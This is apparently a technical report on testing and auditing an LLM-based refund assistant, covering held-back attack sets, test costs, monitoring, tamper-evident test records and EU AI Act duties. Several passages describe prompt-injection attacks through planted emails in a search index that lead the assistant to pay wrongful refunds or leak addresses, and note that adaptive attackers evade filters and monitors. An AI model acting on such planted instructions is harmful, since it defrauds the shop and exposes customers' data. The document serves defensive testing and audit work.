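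These numbers measure whether a defence can be broken, not how often someone will break it. The automated attackers had generous computing power, and when attacking filters they could see the filter's confidence score, which a fraudster in a chat window cannot. "All" also combines the results of hundreds of people. But the participants had only limited information about their targets, as a fraudster would, and anyone with a browser can use the refund assistant.

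The study explains that a good score on old attacks can mean little because the defences had often been designed around examples of known attacks, so testing them on similar examples mostly confirmed that the design had worked. The same thing happens on a small scale in the shop when an employee sees a stored attack succeed, adds a sentence to the system prompt, and reruns the tests until they pass. After a year of this, the prompt is fitted to the test suite, and passing is no longer good evidence that the prompt would stop an attack the suite doesn't include.

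One remedy is for whoever writes new attacks each month to hold back a fifth of them in a separate file that the people editing the prompt never see. If attacks in the regular suite never succeed but the held-back ones succeed 8% of the time, the shop has been fitting its prompt to its tests. A held-back attack has to move to the regular suite once somebody uses it to repair the prompt. The old attacks are still worth running because they catch any edit that reintroduces an old vulnerability.

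### A schedule for the refund assistant

The shop's schedule has to be cheap enough that nobody is tempted to switch it off. If a test conversation uses 12,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens over several model calls, it costs 5.1 cents at the November 2026 price of Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which is $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A smaller model acting as judge adds about 0.6 cents, for a total of roughly 6 cents per conversation. Staff time costs $40 an hour.

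| When | What runs | Conversations | Cost each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change in the repository | The 200 stored tests, once each | 200 | $12 |
| Every night | The full release gate, with a fresh copy of the index | about 720 | $43 |
| Before a model switch | The 200 tests 25 times each, plus 2,500 attempts by an adaptive attacker | 7,500 | $525, plus $1,693 for staff |

An employee can use the daytime run to check whether an edit has broken something. It takes about 16 minutes if the tests run one after another. Changes that pass wait for the nightly gate before they go live. The full gate takes about an hour, so an urgent repair can go through it during the day. The 720 conversations consist of the 300 attack trials from the gate described earlier, 300 conversations with honest customers, and an average of 120 that test for false promises.

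The attacker for the model switch adds about 3 cents per attempt. The staff cost covers two tasks. People label 1,100 replies, at a minute each, to find out whether the judge still works on the new model's output, and six employees spend an afternoon trying to cheat a test copy. With 60 days' notice, the shop can do all this in the first two weeks and keep six weeks for repairs.

With 40 changes a month and four model switches a year, the total is about $30,400:

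- 480 triggered runs cost $5,760.
- 365 nightly runs cost $15,768.
- Four model switches cost $8,872, of which more than three quarters is for staff.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions about tokens. Google bills a model's reasoning as output, so 4,000 extra reasoning tokens per conversation would roughly double the cost of the automated runs. Prices also change. Gemini 4 Carbon's price doubled when its introductory offer ended on 30 November.

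Ignoring exchange rates, $30,400 equals about 300 wrongful refunds at the €100 limit. A small shop that pays ten fraudulent refunds a year should not spend that much to prevent them. It should first have the refund tool's code check who owns an order, which takes a programmer perhaps a day. It could then run the full gate weekly and before releases, saving up to $13,500 a year. The harm from leaked addresses is harder to price, and it is a reason not to cut the nightly run completely.

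The shop can detect several triggers without running test conversations. A nightly script can read the shutdown dates that OpenAI and Microsoft publish in machine-readable form, and compare the model name in recent replies with the one the shop last tested. If the names differ, the script starts the tests for a model switch and alerts someone who can turn off the refund tool.

### Whether monitoring should carry the load

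Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) think this effort is in the wrong place. In their position paper, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, they argue that failures of LLM applications should be expected in normal operation. No complex software is free of defects, and a language model's behaviour varies too much for engineers to prove it correct, as they sometimes can with ordinary code. They think the main obstacle to reliable use is that companies can't detect attacks after deployment. They want something like the teams that watch office computers for intrusions, with logs designed for each of 14 types of threat. One type is drift, which includes changes in what users ask, refreshed indexes and altered configurations.

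A simple calculation supports this position. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in 1,000 and the shop handles 2,000 a day. A gate with 300 independent trials would miss the fault 74% of the time, even if the trials resembled real traffic. A day of live conversations has an 86% chance of including at least one case. Live traffic also contains the stories real customers tell, in their own languages, so no test author has to imagine them.

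Reviewers can also use logs to find suspicious patterns across events that look innocent individually, which testing one conversation at a time would miss. Zhang and colleagues suggest recording which documents the search component retrieves, with their ranks and a digital fingerprint of each passage. If the same email keeps turning up in unrelated customers' chats, or shortly before improper payments, someone should read it.

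But monitoring detects a failure only after it has begun, which may be too late for a refund or a leaked address. If an exact check can detect the failure, the refund tool can run that check before paying. Monitoring is then left for failures that take interpretation to detect, and for those it relies on an imperfect judge. With the earlier judge, which catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of acceptable replies, the shop would get about 62 alarms a day, of which two would be real failures.

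Attackers can also adapt to a monitor. Zhang and colleagues propose searching inputs for signals such as suspicious phrases and commands. Nasr and colleagues found that many of the injections that got past filters looked harmless, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have flagged many more legitimate texts. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, which are probably most of what a shop will see.

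Grok shows the risk of relying on either approach alone. After an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025, xAI promised stricter review of prompt changes and a 24-hour monitoring team. Yet in July, faulty instructions stayed live for 16 hours on a public platform where thousands of people could see the results and complain. Most deployers' chats are private, so a similar fault could last longer.

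The argument for monitoring is strongest for rare failures and new attacks, which tests are least able to catch. Tests before release are still just as useful for faults that the shop can foresee. The shop can also test its monitor. Once a week, it could send a harmless imitation of a known attack through the live chat from an invented customer's account and time how long a person takes to respond. If the response takes two days, the shop should set the refund limit according to how much a fraudster could take in that time.

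## What makes a test result usable as audit evidence

The refund shop tests its assistant mainly to decide whether to release a build, but other people may need the results months later. If an address leaks, for example, a data protection authority may ask what the shop had tested beforehand. By then the shop will have edited the system prompt many times, and the provider may have withdrawn the model. The old results' value as evidence will depend on what the shop recorded when it ran the tests.

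### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Someone who asks for a reproducible test may expect a repeated run to give the same output. A company that rents its model can't guarantee this. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, gives the same warning.

A more modest aim is to repeat the procedure and get a consistent rate. This is possible while the provider still offers the same model version, but a consistent rate from few trials is weak evidence. If a stored run contains 6 false promises in 300 independent conversations, a second run of 300 could contain from 1 to 14 (0.3% to 4.7%) without differing significantly at the 5% level. If the stored run contains 60 in 3,000, a second run of the same size could contain from 41 to 83 (1.4% to 2.8%). NIST has published a statistical method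 that in many cases measures this uncertainty more precisely, and illustrated it with results from 22 models on three benchmarks.

A past test result is traceable if someone can find out exactly which model, instructions, documents, tools and attacks produced it. This does not require running the test again.

| Demand | Rented model, still available | Rented model, withdrawn | Own copy of an open model |
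|---|---|---|---|
| Same output | Not guaranteed | Impossible | Possible where deterministic serving works |
| Consistent rate | Possible with enough trials | Impossible | Possible |
| Traceability | Possible, but the model's identity rests on the provider's word | Possible if the shop kept the records | Possible, including proof of which model ran |

Traceability is the only one of the three that remains after the model is withdrawn, and nobody can add it afterwards. It is enough to answer many questions. For example, if the refund tool's log shows a payment to the wrong person, that build could make such a payment, whether or not it would do so again.

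Traceability is weakest for the model itself. The shop never receives the model's weights, so it can only record the name the provider reports. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save computing power. The shop therefore has to record the provider as well as the model's name. It could also send the same 50 questions every night and compare the answers. If the answers change sharply on a night when the shop changed nothing, it has reason to ask the provider what happened.

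A company that must be able to repeat its tests for years could keep a copy of an open model and run it on its own servers. For a refund shop, this advantage would rarely justify the extra work.

### What an auditor can do once the model is gone

Financial auditors are used to checking events that nobody can repeat, such as last year's sales. Auditing Standard 1105 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, requires enough relevant and reliable evidence. An auditor needs more evidence when the risk is higher, but more evidence of the same kind cannot make up for poor quality. Ten thousand test replies are of little use if the judge that scored them was hardly more accurate than guessing.

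The standard describes several procedures that an auditor can use. Most of them have an equivalent for the refund assistant that works without the model:

- Inspection: the auditor checks that the stored system prompt, documents and tool code are the ones listed in the record.
- Recalculation: the auditor runs the exact checks again on the stored tool logs and recomputes the failure rates.
- Confirmation: the auditor asks the provider which model version answered particular requests, if the provider still has that information.
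- Analytical procedures: the auditor compares the test results with the shop's real payments from the weeks when that build was live.
- Reperformance: the auditor can no longer repeat the conversations, but people can read the stored replies again to see how often the judge was wrong.

The comparison with real payments is especially valuable because it doesn't depend on the shop's choice of attacks. If wrong payments looked rare in the tests but the accounts contain 30 of them, the tests missed something.

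The auditor cannot try a new attack on the old build, and running it on the successor model would only produce evidence about the successor. When a provider announces a retirement date, the shop should therefore run one last large test of the outgoing configuration, with its newest attacks and several hundred ordinary requests. At the earlier prices, 3,000 conversations would cost about $180. The test is worth that cost only if the old build handled enough money or personal data for someone to ask about it later.

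### The test record, field by field

Maiorano gives a small working example of a test record. For each test, the system stored the request's route through the agents, the response text, identifiers for the evidence it used, and labels for any problems. Most of the scores can be recalculated from these fields, and Maiorano recomputed the safety score using only the adversarial tests. But the fields do not identify the system prompt or the model version, which an outsider would also need.

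The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping full logs of the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, the provider, the test code version and all relevant settings. Its guide excludes red-team tests and covers agents only briefly, so the refund shop also has to record its attacks, documents and tools.

The record can identify files by their hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one character of the file changes the string. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A hash can confirm that a file is the original but cannot restore it, so the shop must keep the file too.

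The following record is invented, with shortened hashes. It describes a nightly run of the release gate from the earlier section.

| Field | Entry for the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Run and purpose | Run 2026-1203-01, release decision |
| Change under test | System prompt, line 17: new wording on late returns |
| Earlier runs of this build | One daytime run of 200 tests, 2 failures, both repaired in this build |
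| Model and provider | example-model-2026-10-05, from the developer's own API |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, medium reasoning effort, API version of 21 October |
| System prompt | 40 lines, hash 9c41…e07a |
| Index snapshot | 212 policy documents and 18,406 emails, 6 of them planted; embedding model version 3; hash of the document list 51bd…a3f9 |
| Tools, permissions and filters | Order lookup and refunds, €100 limit, no ownership check in code; hash e810…47c2 |
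| Attack set | Version 14, 300 attacks from 75 base cases, hash 07fe…91b8 |
| Attack generator | Version 2.3, templates only, no attacking model |
| Judge | Exact checks version 31; judge model example-judge-2026-08 with rubric version 9; sensitivity 90%, specificity 97%, from 1,100 labelled replies |
| Trials | 300 attacks, 300 honest customers, 112 tests for false promises; 4 requests timed out and ran again |
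| Outputs and tool traces | All 712 conversations and the 4 timeouts, archive hash b26d…5c10 |
| Results | No wrong payments; 291 of 300 honest customers paid (last release: 293); 5 replies flagged as false promises, 2 confirmed by a person |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 01:00 to 02:04 UTC |
| Decision and approver | Released by the operations manager; a support employee wrote the change |
| Exceptions | No tests yet with photographed receipts. Photo upload stays off in the live chat. Expires 17 December |

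Someone who knows the gate's rules can check the decision from these entries. The 300 attacks produced no wrong payments, as the gate requires, but they came from only 75 base cases, so they are weaker evidence than 300 independent trials. Of the honest customers, 97% got their money, above the required 95%. The data rule out a decline of more than 2.8 points at the one-sided 5% level, just inside the three-point margin. With two confirmed false promises, the sequential test reaches its threshold for release after exactly 112 conversations.

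Without the entry for earlier runs, someone could repeat a test until it passed and present an excellent record that showed only the successful attempt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends labelling each log with its purpose and its relationship to other runs, which would reveal the earlier attempts.

An exception needs a reason, a limit on the harm it could do, and an end date. Without an end date, a temporary exception can last for years because nobody remembers that the missing tests were due. The entry for timeouts matters because a run that silently drops failed requests may drop those in which an attack sent the assistant into an endless loop.

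### Making changes to the record visible

Employees who run the tests can usually access the results, and some will want the build to pass. Natanzi and Tang list insiders with access to logs, prompts and settings among the possible attackers of an LLM system. Their suggested defences include separating duties and requiring approval for changes. In the shop, the person who edits the system prompt should not be able to delete test records or approve an exception to the gate.

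The shop can also link its records so that later changes show. Each record gets a hash that depends on its own content and on the previous hash. If H is the hash function and rₙ is the text of record number n, then

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ followed by rₙ).

Changing last March's record also changes its hash and every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole archive could recompute them all, so the shop has to store the latest hash somewhere that person can't alter it. It could email the hash to its accountant every night, which costs nothing and reveals nothing about customers.

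This method reveals changes to a record, but not whether the original record was true. If an employee enters a false result on the night of the test, the chain of hashes is still valid. The method also does not reveal a run that nobody recorded. The pipeline can reduce this second problem by writing, before the first conversation, an opening entry that lists the planned attacks and number of trials, and a closing entry after the run. An opening entry without a closing one then shows that someone stopped the run or discarded its result.

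### How long to keep records, and whose data they contain

Storage costs are a weak reason to delete test records. On the earlier schedule, the shop runs about 390,000 test conversations a year. At 13,000 tokens each and about four characters per token, that is roughly 20 gigabytes of text, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

Privacy is a better reason not to keep everything. The nightly run uses a fresh copy of the index, so the retrieved passages can include real customers' emails. Anyone who can read the test archive can then read those emails, even if the search component would deny them access. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to limit personal data to what they need and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The possibility that an auditor might want the records one day is a weak justification for keeping every customer's complaints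 for ten years.

The shop can keep the full text of invented emails and store only a document number and a hash for real ones. An auditor can then check which email the model read as long as the shop has the original. If the shop deletes it at the customer's request, that part of the test is no longer traceable, which is acceptable for most passed tests. If a test fails because of a real email, the shop may need to keep the passage longer, with restricted access and a written reason. Hashes of short items such as names need the same protection as the names themselves, because someone can hash a list of likely names and look for a match.

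Tests for discrimination raise a stricter version of the problem because they can require data such as people's ethnicity or health. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, allows companies to process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, including in systems that are not high-risk. They may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The refund shop can test with invented names, so it probably does not need this exception.

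The shop could reasonably keep the full record of each released build while that build is live and for as long afterwards as customers can bring claims, a period that varies by country. Daytime runs matter less, so after 90 days the shop could keep only their settings and counts, except for runs that led to a repair or an exception, which it would keep in full.

### What European law requires

The AI Act uses some of this subject's terms differently. A company that builds an application and puts it into service under its own name is the system's "provider", while a "deployer" is whoever uses the system under its own authority. The refund shop is therefore both. The model's developer is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model". The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so the Act now applies in stages:

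| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for general-purpose models, and adversarial tests of the most capable ones | Model developers | 2 August 2025 |
| People must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system | System providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that create sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | System providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |
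| Tests, documentation and logs for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | System providers, with some duties for deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| The same for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | System providers, with some duties for deployers | 2 August 2028 |

The refund assistant is not a high-risk system, so the Act does not require the shop to test it for wrong payments or keep test records. The system that the recruiter in the earlier example uses to score CVs is high-risk, so Article 9 will require its provider to test it before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Probabilistic thresholds suit a system whose outputs vary, and defining them in advance rules out choosing a pass mark after seeing the results. Article 15 adds requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

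Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation that includes the testing procedures, the metrics, and test logs and reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". The provider must keep this documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. Article 12 covers a different kind of log, which automatically records events while the system is in use. Providers and deployers must keep any of these logs they control for at least six months. A provider that deleted its test logs after six months would break the ten-year rule.

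Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for the technical documentation, but the European Commission has yet to supply it. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an overview last updated in October 2026, reports that the Act's harmonised standard on quality management came out that month and that the rest were still in development. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. For now, a company preparing its tests for December 2027 has to interpret most of the articles itself.

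High-risk systems on the market before the new dates come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing the base model counts as a significant change, and a provider that argues its design has stayed the same will need records to prove it.

The Act also requires a model's developer to provide documentation of the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it. Developers of the most capable models must carry out and document adversarial tests, but these do not replace the system provider's own tests. The amended Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The recruiter's software company could use this to ask for advance notice of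 model changes or confirmation of which version answered a request. The article guarantees neither, so a small customer may still get only the developer's standard terms.

If someone turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may make such a change. Breaching the duties in Article 25 can lead to fines.

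None of these provisions on testing, documentation and logs explicitly requires reproducible results. The new ban on sexual images does use the word "reproducible", but to describe the harm. The ban covers even a system not intended for such images if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no adequate safeguards. A company that offers an image tool therefore has a strong reason to store its attack tests and repeat them. If a known prompt keeps producing such images, the company will find it hard to argue that they were an unforeseeable accident.

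### Voluntary standards and guidance

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. It is voluntary unless a contract makes it binding, and independent bodies certify companies that meet it. The standard requires documented results of monitoring, internal audits and a risk assessment that gives comparable results when repeated. Its controls include verifying AI systems and recording event logs. A certificate shows that a company has procedures for these tasks, but not whether a particular build withstood a set of attacks, so a business customer who needs this information should also ask for the test record.

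American guidance is voluntary too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide in January 2026 for deployers as well as developers, with reproducibility as one of its aims. The guide covers benchmarks, which are only a small part of what the refund shop needs. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* presents another draft, from August 2026, for assessments that an organisation designs around its own objectives, which is closer to the shop's situation.

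The clearest request for reproducibility applies to model developers. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the evaluations it covers to be reproducible. Signing the code is voluntary, and the European Union notes that such codes have limited legal effect. The code does not cover a deployer's own attack tests.

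Regulators have long expected banks to validate their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US regulators on 17 April, replaced the 2011 guidance. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, contains no enforceable standards, and excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". It would therefore not cover a bank's refund assistant. The guidance leaves banks to decide on suitable controls for the systems it excludes, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices.

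Several of its principles would still suit the refund shop. A bank should validate a model it buys, even if the seller keeps the code and data secret. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, it should tell the people concerned and consider limiting its use, much as the shop left photo upload off. The Federal Reserve also mentions documentation as a way to track recommendations and exceptions, but does not ask for results that someone else can reproduce.

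The US standard on audit documentation requires records from which an experienced auditor with no earlier connection to the work can understand what the auditors did, what they found, and who did and reviewed the work. The standard binds auditors of financial statements, not companies that test chatbots, but the shop could check whether its own records are complete in the same way. It could give one record to a programmer from another company and ask them to find the failure rates and the reason for the release.

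### Who runs the tests

Auditing Standard 1105 treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. By that standard, the shop's own tests are weaker evidence, because the people who want to release the build also choose the attacks. But the shop's staff know its customers, and the lies those customers usually tell, better than an outside tester would. The Federal Reserve describes a good critic as someone with expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to bring about changes. Few small companies employ anyone who meets all three conditions for an LLM application.

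The independence of the testing tools is also in question. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo and said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used Promptfoo's tools. OpenAI planned to build the tests into Frontier, its platform for business agents, along with reports that document the tests and track changes over time. It also promised to continue the open-source version. A company could then get its model, agent platform, test attacks, grading and test reports from a single supplier.

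That supplier benefits when its models score well, and could influence the results without falsifying any. It might be slow to add attacks that work well on its own models, or choose default settings under which a borderline reply passes. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI has done this. It also has reason to want accurate tests, since customers who discover faults after release may leave. The open-source code makes manipulation harder to hide, although a customer who uses a hosted service cannot easily check that the service runs the same code.

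The refund shop can keep using the tool and still protect itself. It should stay on one version, store every attack as plain text that other software can run, and rely on exact checks for payments. Once a year, or before it switches to an OpenAI model, it could run the same attacks through another tool and compare the verdicts. Most deployers' wish to release on time is probably a greater threat to honest results than Promptfoo's owner.

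Outside testers avoid some of these conflicts, but customers have trouble telling which testers are competent. Singapore has announced an AI Tester Accreditation Programme, under which the AI Verify Foundation will accredit companies that test AI systems for others. The foundation argues that businesses struggle to find capable testers because nobody has clearly defined a qualified testing firm. EDB (2026), the country's economic development agency, reports that a minister presented the programme on 18 May and that it was due to start by the third quarter of the year.

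Accreditation can establish that a tester has the necessary skills, but the tester still has a financial interest in pleasing the client who pays for the test, as financial auditors do. Accreditation also does not make a test result valid for longer, because the result still describes only the configuration tested.

When a public body organises the tests, the client does not pay the tester. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports on a NIST pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The evaluation included model testing and red teaming, in scenarios such as meal planning. The pilot shows that outsiders can test complete applications, but not that a public body could do so for every shop after every change.

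When changes are frequent, the shop will have to run most tests itself and have an outsider check them. The outsider could visit twice a year, run attacks the shop has never seen against the current build, and rejudge 60 stored conversations drawn at random. If all 60 stored verdicts are right, the outsider can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the verdicts in the archive are wrong. The shop must provide the complete archive, including failed runs, and must not know in advance which conversations the outsider will choose.

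## How organisations test in practice, and what still gets through

In Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot in 2025, AI Verify Foundation and IMDA matched 17 deployers with 16 outside specialist firms that tested their applications. About half of these organisations were in Singapore, and the rest were in Europe, North America, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Sixteen of the 17 applications were live, though seven of those were in beta or open only to a limited group. Twelve, including a coding assistant for software engineers, served an organisation's own staff, and five served customers or citizens.

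### What the participants tested

Most deployers wanted to test for accuracy, robustness, compliance with rules specific to their use, and harmful content. They rarely used standard benchmarks, except to look for harmful content in applications open to the public. This makes sense because harmful content is much the same in any chatbot, but no public benchmark contains the correct summary of a particular patient's file. Most used test sets written for the application, and many added attacks or simulated conversations to cover unusual cases. According to AI Verify Foundation, nobody had the right test data ready, so people and models had to produce it.

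Participants also stressed that they needed human experts at every stage. A model can write a thousand questions about medical reports, but someone with medical knowledge has to decide which omissions could harm a patient and check that the judge treats them as failures.

Microsoft's red team reached a similar view after testing more than 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues value automation because it lets them test more widely, but rely on people for subject expertise, knowledge of other languages and cultures, and emotional judgement, for instance about a reply to a user in distress. They based this on experience and did not compare people with programs on the same product. Models have improved a great deal since the report came out in January 2025, so a program may now be able to do some of this work, but a company still has to decide for itself which mistakes it is willing to take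 responsibility for.

The pilot is weaker evidence about applications like the refund assistant. Relatively few of the 17 used a model as an agent, and most had a person in the workflow who could catch a mistake. Companies that join a testing pilot are probably also more careful than average.

### 27,000 attacks on an airport chatbot

Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions on topics such as check-in, shops and transport. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* describes two tests of it, one by Prism Eval and one by Guardrails AI, an American company that makes safeguards for AI applications. Both tests used a copy of the whole application, including its filters and search component.

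Prism Eval sent about 27,000 adversarial prompts in the six categories of harm it had chosen with the airport. Its judge scored each reply from −2, for a complete refusal, to +4, for detailed harmful information. Only scores of 3 or more counted as successful attacks, so a reply that scored 2 passed, although 2 is closer to full compliance than to refusal on this scale.

Partway through the pilot, Prism Eval upgraded its testing platform. The upgrade did not affect the chatbot, but it broke the test scripts, and the team had to adapt them before it could finish the remaining categories. The case study does not mention a rerun of the earlier ones. If the new version also wrote or scored attacks differently, that could explain some of the difference in results between early and late categories.

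Prism Eval and the airport each spent about 50 hours on the test, and the chatbot's developer spent roughly a week connecting the two systems. That comes to about $5,600 at the $40 an hour assumed for the refund shop, and specialists would cost more. A company that tests continuously builds the connection only once, unless the tool changes again.

Guardrails AI simulated ordinary customers instead of attackers. It generated about 100 conversations on each topic from the airport's information and used three automatic judges to check for invented facts, toxic language and unnecessary refusals. The judge for invented facts split each reply into claims and looked for each one in the airport's documents. Guardrails AI adjusted the judges over three or four rounds until their decisions matched the criteria it had discussed with the airport, and its reviewers then checked a sample of the results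 by hand.

AI Verify Foundation calls 100 conversations per topic statistically robust, which is fair for common faults. But if a fault occurs in 1% of conversations on a topic, 100 independent conversations have a 37% chance of missing it. The testers also changed their priorities midway, after noticing recurring patterns. This helps find more faults but makes the overall failure rate harder to interpret.

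The case study gives no failure rates from either test. Prism Eval reported the average number of steps it needed to get an unwanted reply, but there is no accepted standard for how many steps a public chatbot should withstand. It also compared AskMax with base models, but acknowledged the limits of that comparison. The airport had to judge the results against its own expectations. Prism Eval's plan included a first test, improvements and a follow-up test. Publishing the scores from both tests would have shown other deployers how much such work can achieve.

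### Accuracy tests at Singapore Airlines

IMDA also worked with Singapore Airlines on an outside test, separate from the pilot, by the testing company Resaro. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes the test, which examined the assistant that answers travel questions on the airline's website. The airline and its partners considered five risks, including offensive output and leaks of private data. They concluded that, with the existing safeguards, the main remaining risk was an inaccurate or incomplete answer, for instance about travel requirements.

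The test used 2,800 questions. A model wrote about two-thirds of them from scratch, and the rest were variations on the airline's own test questions, with changes such as synonyms and spelling mistakes. For each question, a model split both the assistant's reply and a reference answer into separate claims, and a judge compared them. Precision (P) is the share of claims in the reply that the reference answer supports. Recall (R) is the share of claims in the reference answer that the reply includes. The F1 score combines them:

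F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the reference answer contains four claims and the reply makes five, three of which match, precision is 60%, recall is 75% and F1 is 67%. Every claim has the same weight, so leaving out a visa requirement lowers the score as much as leaving out a minor detail. Resaro suggests weighting claims by importance in future tests.

Other measures helped to locate the cause of an error by showing whether the search component had found all the necessary documents, whether it had added irrelevant ones, and whether the model had made claims that none of the retrieved documents supported. Resaro left repeated runs of each question to future work.

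Resaro also left out adversarial questions, reasoning that the airline's guardrails had already dealt with them. One of these guardrails places instructions before and after the user's question. Nasr and colleagues broke similar defences, so having guardrails is a weak reason to skip the attacks. But testing accuracy first was reasonable, because the assistant only answers questions from documents the airline selected, and a successful attack would probably do less damage than one on an assistant that pays refunds. Resaro's account, like the one from Changi, contains no scores, so it is useful as a description of a method but does not show how well the assistant performed.

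### What open-source projects test

Code repositories provide evidence about what developers test when no outside firm is involved. In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected test functions from 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications built with them, then classified a sample of 377 functions from the frameworks and 382 from the applications. In the applications, 39% of the sampled tests covered tools and similar resources, 5% covered the model, and around 1% covered prompts. The proportions for the model and prompts were about the same in the frameworks.

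One per cent of 382 is about four tests, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but tests of prompts were clearly rare. Hasan and colleagues warn that without such tests a developer may not notice when a new model version responds differently to an old prompt. However, ten projects contained about 70% of the application tests, and the sample kept roughly the same proportions, so the result mostly describes those ten. The study also counted only Python test functions, so it would have missed the prompt tests that many teams store as data files for a separate tool such as Promptfoo.

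A larger share of projects have at least some relevant tests. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agent projects, including their documentation and configuration files:

| Kind of test | Projects with at least one |
|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 (87.3%) |
| Tests of security or safety | 95 (60.5%) |
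| Evaluations, benchmarks or exercises similar to red-teaming | 78 (49.7%) |
| Tests with prompt injections, jailbreaks or other attacks | 8 (5.1%) |

The neglect is somewhat less serious than the 5.1% suggests, because some of the security tests check limits that hold whatever an attacker persuades the model to do. The project Browser Use, for example, tests that its agent cannot open prohibited websites. Such a limit may protect users better than another injection test would. But in 45 projects, Dai and colleagues found a route by which text from a web page, file or tool could influence a later action. Thirty-nine of these projects had some form of approval or authorisation control, and without an attack test their developers cannot know whether it covers every such route.

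Even the ordinary code around the model is often poorly tested. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied ten widely used agents, focusing on the code that processes the model's output, for instance by turning it into a tool call. On average, the agents' tests ran only 44% of the lines in this code. The researchers also planted small faults in it. On average, 33.6% of these faults made a test fail, with a range from 3.6% to 70.9%.

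A test can feed the code a prepared model output and get the same result every time, so the variability of language models does not excuse this gap. Xiong and colleagues built a program that generates such tests, and it found 88 previously unknown bugs in the ten agents. A refund shop with a limited budget might find more faults with these tests than with the same number of extra jailbreaks.

### What companies say about replacing a model

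A company's private tests may be better than those in public repositories, but companies seldom publish details. Maiorano's account of 38 runs through a release gate is an exception. Most other evidence comes from surveys, including a monthly series by VentureBeat.

*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents to the October survey worked for companies that had replaced the model in a live application during the previous year. Of those respondents, 70% said the replacement took at least a few weeks of engineering work beyond changing the model itself, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% found it almost effortless. By comparison, the refund shop's plan to test and repair its assistant within 60 days looks realistic, though it leaves little time to spare.

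### Failures after a passed test

VentureBeat also asked whether an AI agent or feature had passed a company's tests and then failed in use. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that half of the 157 organisations in the June survey had experienced such a failure in front of customers during the previous year, and a quarter had experienced more than one. Renascence, in a summary of the July survey, gives 49% of 108 companies. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports 61% for August, and Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, reports 42% for October. These percentages do not all measure the same thing:

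| Survey | Percentage of whom | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | All respondents | A failure that affected customers | 50% |
| July | All respondents | A problem visible to customers | 49% |
| August | Respondents whose organisations test before release | A failure that affected customers | 61% |
| October | Respondents who test before release | Any failure that testing missed | 42%, about half of which reached customers |

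The rise from July to August may come entirely from the change in who was counted. If 82% of August's respondents worked for organisations that test before release, 61% of that group would equal 50% of all respondents, the same as in June.

In October's survey, about 21% of those who test reported a failure that reached customers, down from 61% in the earlier survey. A difference in the questions or the respondents is a much more likely explanation than a real improvement. If both surveys covered the previous 12 months, ten of those months overlapped. For the rate to fall that far, most of the affected companies would have had their only failures in the two months that the later survey no longer covered.

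Plumb describes the July and August respondents as separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* gives a similar warning about the June survey, which covered companies with at least 100 employees. People who have just dealt with a failure may be more willing to answer questions about reliability, or more reluctant to admit the failure, so the direction of any bias is unknown. Even a random sample of 157 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

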